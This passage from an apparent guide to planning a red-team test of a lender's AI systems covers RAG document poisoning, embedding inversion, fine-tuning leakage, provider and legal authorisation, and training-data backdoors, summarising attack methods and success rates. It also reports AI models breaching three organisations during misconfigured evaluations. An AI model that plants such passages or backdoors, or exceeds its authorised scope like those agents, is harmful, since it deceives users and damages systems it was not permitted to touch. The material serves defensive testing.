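| Prompt assembly | How the system labels passages and separates them from its instructions | A false "approved by" line makes a passage look official |
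| Generation and output | Whether planted instructions work, and what other software does with the answer | A planted link appears in a customer's answer |

**Retrieval permissions.** Suppose 3,000 of the 40,000 passages contain procedures for staff, who search the same store from their own screens. Testers should query the index directly with a customer's credentials, bypassing the model, and check whether it returns any of those passages. OWASP AI Exchange counts a returned passage as a failure even if the model would decline to use it. In System B, the restricted text would already have gone to the outside provider.

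The permission check should follow a fixed rule, so testers learn little by repeating the same query hundreds of times and more by varying the user and the access group. If the staff passages fall into 12 access groups, testers can try each one as a customer, as a junior employee and without logging in, which makes 36 combinations. They should also check saved search results. Bahmad recommends tying these to the right user group, since the system could otherwise give one user's result to another.

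To test whether an attacker could plant a document, testers should submit a test page through the route an attacker would use, instead of pasting it into the model's prompt. They then check, in order, whether the page reaches the index, whether the search retrieves it, and whether the model follows the instructions in it. A normal answer alone would not show whether the model received the page but did not follow the instructions, or never received the page.

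OWASP AI Exchange also advises testers to include pages that are unlikely to rank first, since later ranking steps can bring up unexpected passages. At the lender, testers could write 20 pages about an invented savings account and ask System B about it. Real customers would be very unlikely to see the result, because no such account exists.

Some of those pages should have a false author, date or source. If editors can type "Compliance Department" into the author field and the system passes that label to the model, an attacker may be able to pass off their own text as the department's.

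Embeddings preserve information about the original text, even though a person can't read them. SecureLayer7's *Vector and embedding weaknesses* explains that an attacker with access to the embeddings can reconstruct an approximation of that text. A tester who also has the embedding model can embed a guess, such as a sentence containing a particular employee's name, and measure how close it is to a stored embedding. Better guesses are closer, so the tester can use the distance to refine each guess.

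The lender should first check whether the vector store keeps the original text beside each embedding, as many do. If it does, a thief with a full copy can read the text directly, so testing whether text can be reconstructed from the embeddings adds little. That test is more useful when embeddings are sent or stored without their text, for instance in an outside search service or a separate backup. Testers can run it on 500 exported embeddings and count how many names or account details they recover correctly.

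**Deletion.** Finally, testers should remove a planted page from the editing system, check whether it also disappears from the index and any stored search results, and record how long each step takes. System B's index updates at night, so a page that an editor deletes at nine in the morning could keep appearing in answers for most of the day. Before anybody plants a page in production, the lender needs a way to remove it from the index immediately.

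### How document poisoning works

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses planted documents, meant to make a RAG system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. The attacker could add passages to the collection but could not read it or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever, the part of the system that searches for passages.

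As with indirect prompt injection, the search must return the planted passage and the model must act on it. Zou and colleagues wrote each passage in two parts, one for each condition. They first wrote text that would make the model give the wrong answer if it read nothing else, then added text that made the passage resemble the question. *TRIS* (2026), a later paper on defences, explains that an attacker with no knowledge of the retriever can repeat the question in the passage. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can use gradients to find better wording.

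In an attack on the lender, such a passage might begin "What is the fee for repaying a loan early?" and then falsely state that the fee is £900. It needs no command to the model, so a filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would miss it.

The attack planted five passages per question and produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset. The collection held 2,681,468 genuine passages, and the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. Zou and colleagues tried five other attacks for comparison, and each succeeded on fewer than 70% of questions.

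A planted passage competes only with passages about the same question, so this result is less surprising than the size of the collection suggests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined the top five search results for 50 of the dataset's questions and found that, for most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. Five planted passages could therefore outnumber the genuine evidence or replace it entirely. Zhang and colleagues argue that planting so many takes substantial resources and makes discovery more likely.

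The proposed attack instead uses one passage per question. The passage contains the question, a statement that the correct answer is outdated, and a claim that the latest data support the attacker's answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage as ordinary prose so that it can also affect answers to related questions.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a short story. A language model writes a passage that acknowledges the old answer, describes an invented event that supposedly made it obsolete and names several institutions that supposedly accept the new one. The same model then stands in for the target system's model, reading the passage and answering the question. If it doesn't give the attacker's answer, the attacker's program revises the passage.

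Lu and colleagues tested the attack on four models, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. Its success rates ranged from 61% to 91%. It matched the best rival attack under the same limit of one passage per question, or beat it by up to 11 percentage points.

| Dataset | Genuine passages in the test collection | Success rate across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% |
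| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% |

These collections were much smaller than the one in *PoisonedRAG*. The Natural Questions collection had little more than one genuine passage per question, so a planted passage had almost no relevant competition. Success rates were lowest on the largest collection, but the datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that size was the cause. The four models were also small, and Lu and colleagues tested no defences. The lender can conclude that one well-written page may be enough, but not that it would work 61% of the time on System B.

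The lender's testers can measure that themselves by comparing three kinds of page about the invented savings account: one that only states a false interest rate, one that calls the correct rate outdated, and one that tells a story about a change in policy. The lender would also need to plant several genuine-looking pages with the correct rate, or the false page would again have no competition.

### Why a planted document is usually easier to remove

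None of these attacks changes the model's weights. Zou and colleagues state that their attack poisons neither the model's training data nor the retriever's. The attack therefore stops when the passage no longer reaches the model, whereas after training-data poisoning the lender has to deploy an earlier version of the model or retrain it.

Someone still has to find the passage before removing it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can persist across queries and sessions, and a false update that reads like an ordinary help page may go unnoticed for months. The lender can make the search much shorter by logging which passages the system fetched for each answer, so that an investigator who starts with one wrong answer has only a few to check.

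Copies can also bring the attack back. If the planted page came from the insurance partner, the next night's update may add it to the index again. Someone may have pasted System B's wrong answer into a new help page, which the system will index as a separate source. Deleting the planted page also doesn't help a customer who has already acted on a false repayment fee. The lender should therefore treat write access to the document sources as a serious permission, even though it can rebuild the vector store overnight.

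### Fine-tuning data can leak

OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* argues that companies must protect data in the development environment as well as in the live system, because AI developers need real data, while conventional programmers can often test with invented records. For System C, copies of the 20,000 tickets may be in the monthly export, an engineer's working folder and old backups. Each copy belongs in the asset list, because a thief would take the least protected one.

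The tickets may also leak through the model. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the text in its examples, and it may memorize a distinctive phrase or number exactly. A customer without access to the file store could then receive part of another customer's ticket in a reply.

To test this, testers can give System C the opening of each past conversation and compare its draft with what followed. They should count only matching details that were missing from the opening and that the model would be unlikely to guess, such as an eight-digit account number, and ignore stock phrases such as "thank you for your patience". The lender's engineers should also tell them whether the model was trained to predict the whole conversation or only the staff replies, since it is more likely to repeat text it learned to predict.

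Two comparisons help testers tell where a match came from. They can give the same openings to the published model, which was not trained on the lender's tickets, and they can test System C with openings from tickets that the lender left out of the fine-tuning data. If System C reproduces account numbers from the tickets used to fine-tune it much more often than in either comparison, fine-tuning is the likely cause.

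The lender runs this model itself, so the testers can try all 20,000 tickets instead of a sample. At ten seconds each, trying every ticket once would take about 56 hours. If they tried only 600 and found no leaks, about 100 of the 20,000 could still leak. Even a full run could miss a detail that appears in only one draft in fifty, so testers should repeat the most sensitive tickets.

Any leaks the testers find show that the model has retained the data, which is a reason to change the fine-tuning set. To find out whether an outsider could exploit these leaks, the testers would have to submit the same openings as customer tickets and see whether staff notice the leaked details before sending the draft.

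### The lender's decisions

Once the list is complete, the lender decides on each permission by considering whether an attacker in the threat model could plausibly reach the asset, how much harm a mistake by the testers could do, and whether the lender has a tested way to restore the asset. If it doesn't, the testers get no write permission for that asset. The lender also considers time, because the test lasts only 21 days and a week spent on the logging service would leave less time for System B.

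In the table below, "Pending" means that the lender will decide when it considers training-time attacks.

| Asset | Read | Write | Attack host | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A's weights | Yes, a copy | Pending | No | Testers need the model's structure to search for evasions |
| Weights behind System B | No | No | No | The lender does not hold them, and the provider has not consented |
| System C's weights | Yes, a copy | Pending | No | The memorisation test needs thousands of private runs |
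| Model registry | Names of saved models | No | Yes | An intruder who replaced a saved model could control the next release |
| System prompts | Yes | No | No | Reading them saves days, and an outsider may extract them anyway |
| Vector store | Yes, through test accounts and 500 exported embeddings | Only through the editing system | Yes, on a copy | It combines restricted text with several routes for attack |
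| Embedding model | Yes | No | No | Testers need it to recover text, but replacing it would break every search |
| Help pages | No | Yes, up to 50 marked pages | No | A dishonest editor or a stolen editor's account is a realistic threat |
| Partner's file feed | No | No | No | The partner has not consented |
| System A's training data | 2,000 records without names | Pending | No | Membership tests need known examples |
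| System C's fine-tuning data | Yes, on the lender's machines | Pending | No | Testers must compare drafts with real tickets |
| Labelling tool | No | Pending | Yes, on a copy with invented payments | Whoever controls the tool controls the labels |
| Evaluation sets | No | No | No | Only three people can change them, and the lender will review their access itself |
| Logs | Testers' own sessions | No | No | Testers need to know which model version they reached, but other entries contain customers' data |
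| Agent memory | No | No | No | None exists |

The exclusions affect what the testers can claim in the final report. The partner's feed adds files to the same index as the help pages, but the testers will not have tried to attack through it. OWASP AI Exchange treats an untested ingestion route as a finding, so the report should list the feed as untested even if none of the 50 help pages misleads System B.

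The lender should also date the table. If the content team connects a new document source in the second week, the testers should not touch it until someone has added it to the table and decided whether to include it.

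## Finding out who can authorise the test

A "Yes" in the lender's asset table is valid only if the lender has the right to give it. A client can consent to attacks on what it controls, but System B depends on several parties that have no contract with the testers. The lender can identify most of these parties from its asset list.

| Party behind System B | What the lender can authorise alone | What it cannot authorise alone |
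|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Attacks on the lender's own web page and filters | Attempts to bypass the model's safeguards |
| Cloud host | Tests of the lender's own account, within the host's rules | Attacks on systems that other customers share |
| Vector-store vendor | Attacks on a copy of the software that the lender runs | Attacks on the vendor's computers |
| Insurance partner | Tests of how the lender handles files it has already received | Planting a file in the partner's feed |
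| Customers and staff | Uses of their data that data-protection law allows | Any other use of their data |

The lender runs the vector-store software itself. If the vendor hosted the database as a service, the lender would need its permission too.

The provider has its own suppliers. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, for example, gives customers 30 days to object when OpenAI adds a sub-processor, meaning another company that handles their data. This right to object doesn't authorise customers to attack the sub-processor's systems.

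Authority is also divided within the lender. The head of support can approve attacks on System B's prompts but not on the model registry, which the platform team owns. devansh recommends written authorisation with names, signatures and dates. Each owner in the asset table should sign for their own assets.

### What two model providers allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), updated on 21 October 2026 and effective from 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The changelog lists neither ban among the October changes, so a client that tests before November shouldn't assume the earlier rules were looser. OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case, but each applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. The lender's request should therefore name the testing firm.

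However, OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, an undated guide for developers, recommends that they red-team their own applications. One of its examples is a prompt injection that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. The two documents are consistent if the ban protects OpenAI's safeguards and the advice concerns the customer's application. A prompt that tries to make System B quote a false interest rate tests the lender's instructions and filters, whereas one that asks for help building a weapon tests OpenAI's safeguards. But the same technique can test both, and the policy does not define "unsolicited", so the lender should request authorisation before testing. OpenAI explains how to do this in its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy.

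Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits legal security testing that the system's owner has authorised, but it forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to produce output that its developer prohibits) and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy's effective date is 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary.

Anthropic applies these rules to customers who use its Claude models through a cloud provider and to the end users of products built on Claude. If Claude were the model behind System B, testers using the lender's chat window would have to follow them even without an Anthropic account, and the cloud host's permission would not replace Anthropic's.

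Anthropic also forbids using its products to plant content that misrepresents its author or origin in the sources AI systems use. Its example is a network of websites posing as unaffiliated sources, so the rule seems aimed at public deception. But the lender's testers plan to plant help pages with false authors, so if they want Claude to write those pages, they should say so in their request.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
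|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Recommends testing one's own application but bans "unsolicited safety testing" | Allows it with the system owner's authorisation |
| Bypassing the model's safeguards | Banned unless OpenAI grants an exception | Banned without Anthropic's prior authorisation |
| Load testing | Not mentioned in the usage policies | Bans denial-of-service attacks but does not mention ordinary load tests |
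| Uploading poisoned fine-tuning data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Other documents may prohibit a test that the usage policy doesn't mention. OpenAI's services agreement (version 050125) forbids customers to disrupt its services or bypass rate limits, which would rule out many load tests. Customers also promise that they have the rights to everything they submit. The lender might keep that promise by writing the poisoned dataset itself, but OpenAI could still treat the upload as an attempt to circumvent its safeguards if the data weakened the model's refusals.

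The agreement also lets OpenAI suspend a customer that breaks its policies, without warning if necessary, so an unauthorised test could make System B unavailable to real customers. Normally neither side owes the other indirect damages, such as lost profits, but this protection doesn't apply if the customer has broken the restrictions on use, which include a ban on bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations". The agreement caps each side's total liability at the last twelve months' payments, except for wilful misconduct, and OpenAI might argue that a planned bypass counts as wilful misconduct.

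The request to the provider should therefore give the dates, the accounts, the names of the testers and the kinds of attack. It should also give the expected traffic, which for the test planned earlier is 2,990 runs at about one every ten seconds. If the provider is OpenAI, the lender can attach a distinct "safety identifier" to the testers' traffic. OpenAI offers these optional codes to trace activity to one user of a customer's application, and they would help it tell the testers from the lender's real customers.

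### What two cloud hosts allow

Cloud hosts mainly want to protect shared equipment and other customers. Amazon Web Services has long let customers test a published list of its services without asking first, but it bans denial-of-service attacks and floods of requests. In June 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests of its Azure cloud. It also bans denial-of-service tests, and testers may not access other customers' data.

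Both hosts can revise their rules, so the lender should save dated copies before the test and check for changes on the first day. It should also check that the rules cover the exact service it uses. Permission to attack a virtual server in the lender's account doesn't necessarily cover a managed database there, because the host runs the database software.

### Computer-misuse law

A tester who goes beyond these permissions may commit a crime as well as a breach of contract. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It is a separate offence to knowingly send code or commands and intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The Act's definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data, so poisoning someone else's dataset could count as damage.

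The US Supreme Court narrowed the first offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The court did not decide whether a written rule is enough to put something off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed. It is therefore unclear whether a tester with a valid account who jailbreaks a model against the provider's terms exceeds authorised access.

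Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. This lowers the risk of prosecution, but it doesn't stop companies from suing, which the Act allows in some circumstances.

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to try to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt doesn't have to succeed or do any damage, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 3 carries up to ten years and covers unauthorised acts by people who intend to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or who are reckless about doing so. Planting false passages in another company's document collection could fall under section 3.

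Consent under the UK Act must come from somebody entitled to give it, so the lender's signature would not authorise an attack on the insurance partner's server. A tester who honestly believed that the lender could consent might have a defence, since both offences require knowledge that the act is unauthorised. That defence would be hard to argue if the tester had read "The partner has not consented" in the asset table.

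The 1990 Act contained no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025, Dan Jarvis, the UK's security minister, said the government was looking at creating one. Such a defence would mainly help researchers who find flaws without being asked to look. Commissioned testers can ask for permission, and should do so whether or not the law changes.

### What safe-harbour promises cover

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated conditions. It binds only the organisation that makes it. If a researcher testing one company's product reaches a supplier's server, the supplier can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges.

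The major providers' promises mostly concern ordinary security flaws. In its bug-bounty policy, published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who, "in our sole determination", act in good faith and follow its rules. The rules exclude jailbreaks from the programme and forbid tools that generate substantial traffic. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes systems run by third parties and adversarial testing of models. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* also excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms and invites researchers to apply.

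HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, offers a broader promise that its clients can adopt. Its AI Research Safe Harbor, described in *Safe Harbor*, covers good-faith attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. Clients must opt in, and doing so does not add any systems to the programme's scope. HackerOne also argues that an organisation should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, a power Anthropic reserves for itself. The difference matters most when a test goes wrong, because the company judging the researcher may also be the one harmed.

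A promise not to sue may still let the provider close the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes that companies can enforce their usage policies by closing accounts as well as by taking legal action, and proposes protection from both. For the lender, losing the account could be worse than a legal threat, because System B would stop working. Its testers should rely on specific written permission and treat safe harbours as a fallback.

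### When personal data restricts the test

Customers and staff don't have to approve the test individually. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the lender needs a lawful basis for using their data, and consent is only one of several. Organisations should also test their security measures regularly under the regulation. But the lender may use only the personal data necessary for the test, and real records are hard to justify if invented ones would work as well.

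The testers' 50 help pages for the vector store should contain no real customer's details. System B sends retrieved passages to the outside provider, so a test page with real details could disclose somebody's data even if the attack failed. The 500 exported embeddings need protection too, because removing the original text does not make them anonymous.

Some tests try to recover identities. Section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that removed the identifying details. The lender is giving its testers 2,000 payment records without names for the membership tests. The written permission should explicitly allow or forbid attempts to link those records to people.

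The testing firm will normally be a processor, a company that handles personal data on the lender's behalf, and needs a written contract for that work. The provider of any AI tool the testers use may be another processor. A tester who pastes customer tickets into an outside model to look for patterns sends them to a company the lender may never have approved. The contract should list the permitted tools by name.

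Prompts are harder to control because customers can type anything into System B, including health details or someone else's account number. If an attack reveals a real customer's data, the testers should keep only the minimum evidence and tell the lender at once. A 2024 version of OpenAI's bug-bounty rules required researchers in this position to stop testing, submit a report immediately and delete all copies.

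The lender then has to decide whether the event is a reportable breach. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws leave this unclear, and that a written authorisation may help distinguish research from a breach. The authorisation is unlikely to help if the test shows one customer's data to another, who had no authority to see it. Under the UK GDPR, the lender would generally have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

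### How much to test around a hosted model

Security firms and practitioners differ over how much testing a hosted model needs. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), which the Cloud Security Alliance also published, tells clients that established providers take on the security of their own endpoints, the addresses to which a client's software sends requests. A post by devansh criticises clients who use OpenAI's service, assume it is secure, and then put personal data in prompts or execute the model's output without checking it. It advises, "Even with third-party models, test your integration."

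The two positions are largely compatible, and neither suggests that a client should break into its provider's servers. Schellman, which updated its page in June 2026, also tells clients to protect their access keys, consider how their application displays the model's output, and keep logs so that misuse doesn't leave them with a large bill. devansh lists outside services that the client doesn't control among the things to exclude.

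They do differ in emphasis, which could change a test. A client that read only Schellman's answer about hosted models might check its keys and web page but never try prompt injection, assuming the provider had dealt with it. But a provider can keep intruders out of its servers while its model still follows instructions in one of the lender's help pages. Sinha and colleagues say that components can be secure individually but vulnerable in combination, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if it has the right controls around them. The lender can't repair the provider's model, but it can test whether its own controls limit the damage.

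The lender has to rely on documents to assess the provider's side. OpenAI's services agreement lets customers request, once a year, a copy of OpenAI's most recent independent security audit. The audit is useful evidence about the provider's controls, but it cannot show how the model behaves with the lender's prompts and documents.

If the provider refuses permission to attack the model, the testers can still test much of the integration. To test the web page, they can temporarily replace the model with a short program that always returns a malicious answer, and see whether the page runs it. They can query the vector store directly to check its permissions. They can also try planted help pages on an open-weight model running on the lender's machines. Success would show that an attack is plausible but not how often it would work on System B, since attacks often transfer poorly between models.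 The final report should list the provider's model as untested.

### Enforcing the boundary when the tester is an AI agent

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

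A written boundary would have protected those organisations only if the test setup had also enforced it. Enforcement matters more with an AI agent than with a human tester, who may stop at an unfamiliar server and ask who owns it. An agent can take many more steps before anybody looks at its logs, and it may also open one of the lender's planted pages and follow the instructions there.

The lender should therefore require that the testing machines block all outgoing connections except those to an agreed list of addresses. The agent's accounts should work only on the systems in scope, so that a command sent to another system by mistake fails. Before the test starts, and again after any change to the setup, somebody should try to reach a harmless address outside the list from the agent's environment and confirm that the connection fails. If the agent needs an outside model, the list has to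 include that model's address, and the testers should make sure that the agent can't use it as a route to other systems.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, gives approved security professionals access to Claude with fewer cyber restrictions. The tier that covers penetration testing requires firms to have outbound network controls, background checks and company-controlled devices. The program forbids denial-of-service attacks in every tier.

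The programme covers Claude as a testing tool but doesn't authorise attacks on Claude, because Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. A firm approved for internal work needs separate approval to use this access for clients. Anthropic aims to review applications for the penetration-testing tier in two weeks, although high demand is causing delays. It aims to review applications for client services in about another week. Together these reviews could take as long as the lender's 21-day test, so the firm should have both approvals before the test begins.

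Participants in the programme must normally let Anthropic retain their data. If the testers use Claude to analyse System C's tickets, Anthropic may keep copies even if it has no other role in the lender's systems. The lender could provide invented tickets for that part of the work, or require the testers to use a model that runs on the lender's own machines.

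## Deciding whether training-time attacks are permitted

Five entries in the lender's asset table are still pending: write access to the weights of Systems A and C, to each system's training data, and to the labelling tool. A tester could use any of these to change what a model learns, so the lender has to decide whether to allow training-time attacks and, if so, where. System B isn't part of this decision, because its provider controls the training and planting a help page doesn't change its weights.

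### How the attacks work and what access they need

Label flipping means changing the correct answers in the training data. If somebody relabels a fraudulent payment as genuine, System A learns to give similar payments lower fraud scores. The attacker needs an analyst's account, write access to the stored labels, or a way to deceive an analyst.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker manipulates training so that the model gives a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. OWASP's *Development-time threats* gives the example of a model that passes fraudulent payments of one particular amount. At the lender, a fraudster might use stolen cards to send payments of exactly £613.37 while an accomplice among the analysts labels them as genuine. Once the model has learned the pattern, the fraudster can use the same amount for later thefts.

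OWASP distinguishes backdoors from sabotage, which makes a model perform worse on ordinary inputs. A good test set should expose sabotage, but it is unlikely to expose a backdoor because it probably doesn't contain the trigger. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights either.

Fine-tuning poisoning applies the same methods to a smaller dataset. Each of System C's training examples contains a customer's ticket and the reply staff sent, and the customer's rating decides whether the lender uses the example. An outside attacker can write the ticket and give the rating but doesn't control the reply. A dishonest staff member controls the reply and could get a friend to send the tickets and rate the replies as helpful.

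An attacker can also tamper with the weights or the training code instead of the data. They might replace a saved model in the registry, or change the code so that it relabels certain payments just before training. Some file formats for saved models can carry malicious code that runs when other software opens the file. If the attacker tampers with a model before the lender obtains it, the lender may fine-tune it without noticing. A digital signature on System C's original model would show that the file hasn't changed since its developer signed it, but not that the developer's training data was clean.

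| Attack | What the attacker changes | Who could do it at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Fraud labels | Any of 25 analysts, or someone who can write to the data warehouse |
| Backdoor in System A | Labels on payments that contain a trigger | An analyst working with someone who can send payments |
| Fine-tuning poisoning | Tickets, replies or ratings | Support staff and, in part, customers |
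| Tampering with weights | Saved models | Six engineers, or an intruder in the registry |
| Tampering with training code | The code or the libraries it uses | Engineers, or an outside supplier of a library |

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists its test for poisoned training sets under the model layer and its test for fine-tuning poisoning under infrastructure. A client that orders only the model tests would therefore leave out the fine-tuning test, which is the one that fits System C.

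### How small a dose can work

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a large training set. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker who gains control of an address can change the image after the dataset's creators have checked it. The researchers calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60. The other method targets datasets built from periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. The attacker makes a malicious edit just before the copy, so it stays in the dataset even if an editor soon reverses it.

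Neither result shows how much poisoned data an attack requires. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

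The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times, producing 72 models.

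The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard training set (tokens) | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
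| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The number of poisoned examples needed during fine-tuning also depended little on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. The attack worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), about 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500 were enough to make a model comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present.

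These numbers depend on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, the number of examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Their largest model was also much smaller than today's leading models, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. They did not test whether the backdoors in their 72 models would survive the further training that turns a model into a commercial assistant.

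Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pre-training data so that an agent would run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger, then trained the agent further on clean data. The poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training text, or about 500,000 documents. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a common type of file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string.

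They then reduced the number of documents containing the rare string to 2,500. That was still ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, yet the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run, and the two experiments differ in several other ways, but it is a good reason not to treat 250 documents as a general threshold.

For sabotage, the share of poisoned data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε increased. The damage roughly followed *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* were fitted to the results. Halving the share would halve the damage if *a* were 1, but cut it to a quarter if *a* were 2. Because *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, a tester who measures the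 damage at only one share can't reliably predict it at another.

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new images of those four digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

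Their explanation is that every poisoned image contained both a low digit and a patch, so those images alone did not show which of the two went with the false label. The clean images included low digits with other labels and no patch, which made the patch the better predictor of the false label. This complicates OWASP's advice to add clean data as a defence, and means that a batch of poisoned records may look harmless when tested alone. The lender's testers should put their poisoned records into the full set of 900,000, since a small sample could give a misleading result.

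None of these experiments used a fraud classifier, so they don't establish how many false labels would damage System A. They do show that the lender shouldn't dismiss the amount of poisoned data just because it is a tiny percentage of the total.

### Whether the poison can be removed

Removing poison should be easier after a test than after a real attack, because the testers know every record they changed. The lender can restore those records and retrain, or return to a model it saved before the test. The evidence on removing poison without full retraining is mixed, particularly for further training on clean data.

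*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor in three agent models that worked every time before clean fine-tuning and 7% to 20% of the time afterwards. When the researchers used a method designed to make the backdoor last, it worked 21% to 74% of the time after fine-tuning. Other experiments produced results at both extremes.

| Experiment | Later training | Backdoor success afterwards |
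|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Clean fine-tuning | 7–20%, down from 100% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 examples that contradicted the backdoor | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | About 100,000 clean examples | Near zero |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Clean training on pairs of better and worse answers | The trigger no longer made a visible difference |
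| Hu and colleagues, largest model | All later training stages, with clean data | 92.7% of prompts, in at least one of 32 tries |

The experiments used different models, backdoors and measures, so the table can't show which kind of clean training is best. In System C's monthly fine-tuning, last month's backdoor disappears if the engineers start again from the original published model and the new tickets are clean, but it may remain if they continue from last month's version.

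Another option is unlearning, which adjusts the trained model without full retraining. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reports that unlearning worked well when the researchers knew the trigger accurately. A method tested for comparison reduced one model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 40% to 12%. According to *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), removing one backdoor can suppress others, although an attacker could design a backdoor to avoid this.

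Results for classifiers are similarly uneven. OWASP describes a method that makes a model forget both its normal task and any backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a little clean data. On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, this was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. But *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that success varied with the type of attack. One method kept an image classifier accurate when removing 2,500 falsely labelled images, but not when removing 5,000.

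Full retraining doesn't always undo a real attack either. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that if investigators find only some of the poisoned records, the rest will poison the new model too. To avoid this in a test, the testers should write down every change before they make it and give the lender the list.

### Turning risk appetite into questions

Clients often describe their risk appetite as "low" or "moderate", but a tester can't tell from that whether to change 45 labels or 450. The lender can reach a usable answer by asking who could be harmed, how much it is willing to lose, how quickly it could restore the model, and how it would prove that the poison was gone.

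| Question | Too vague to use | An answer the testers can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed? | "Possibly some customers" | "No customers, because the copied model will not score real payments" |
| What is the largest acceptable loss? | "Minimal" | "No customer money, and up to £5,000 for computing and staff time" |
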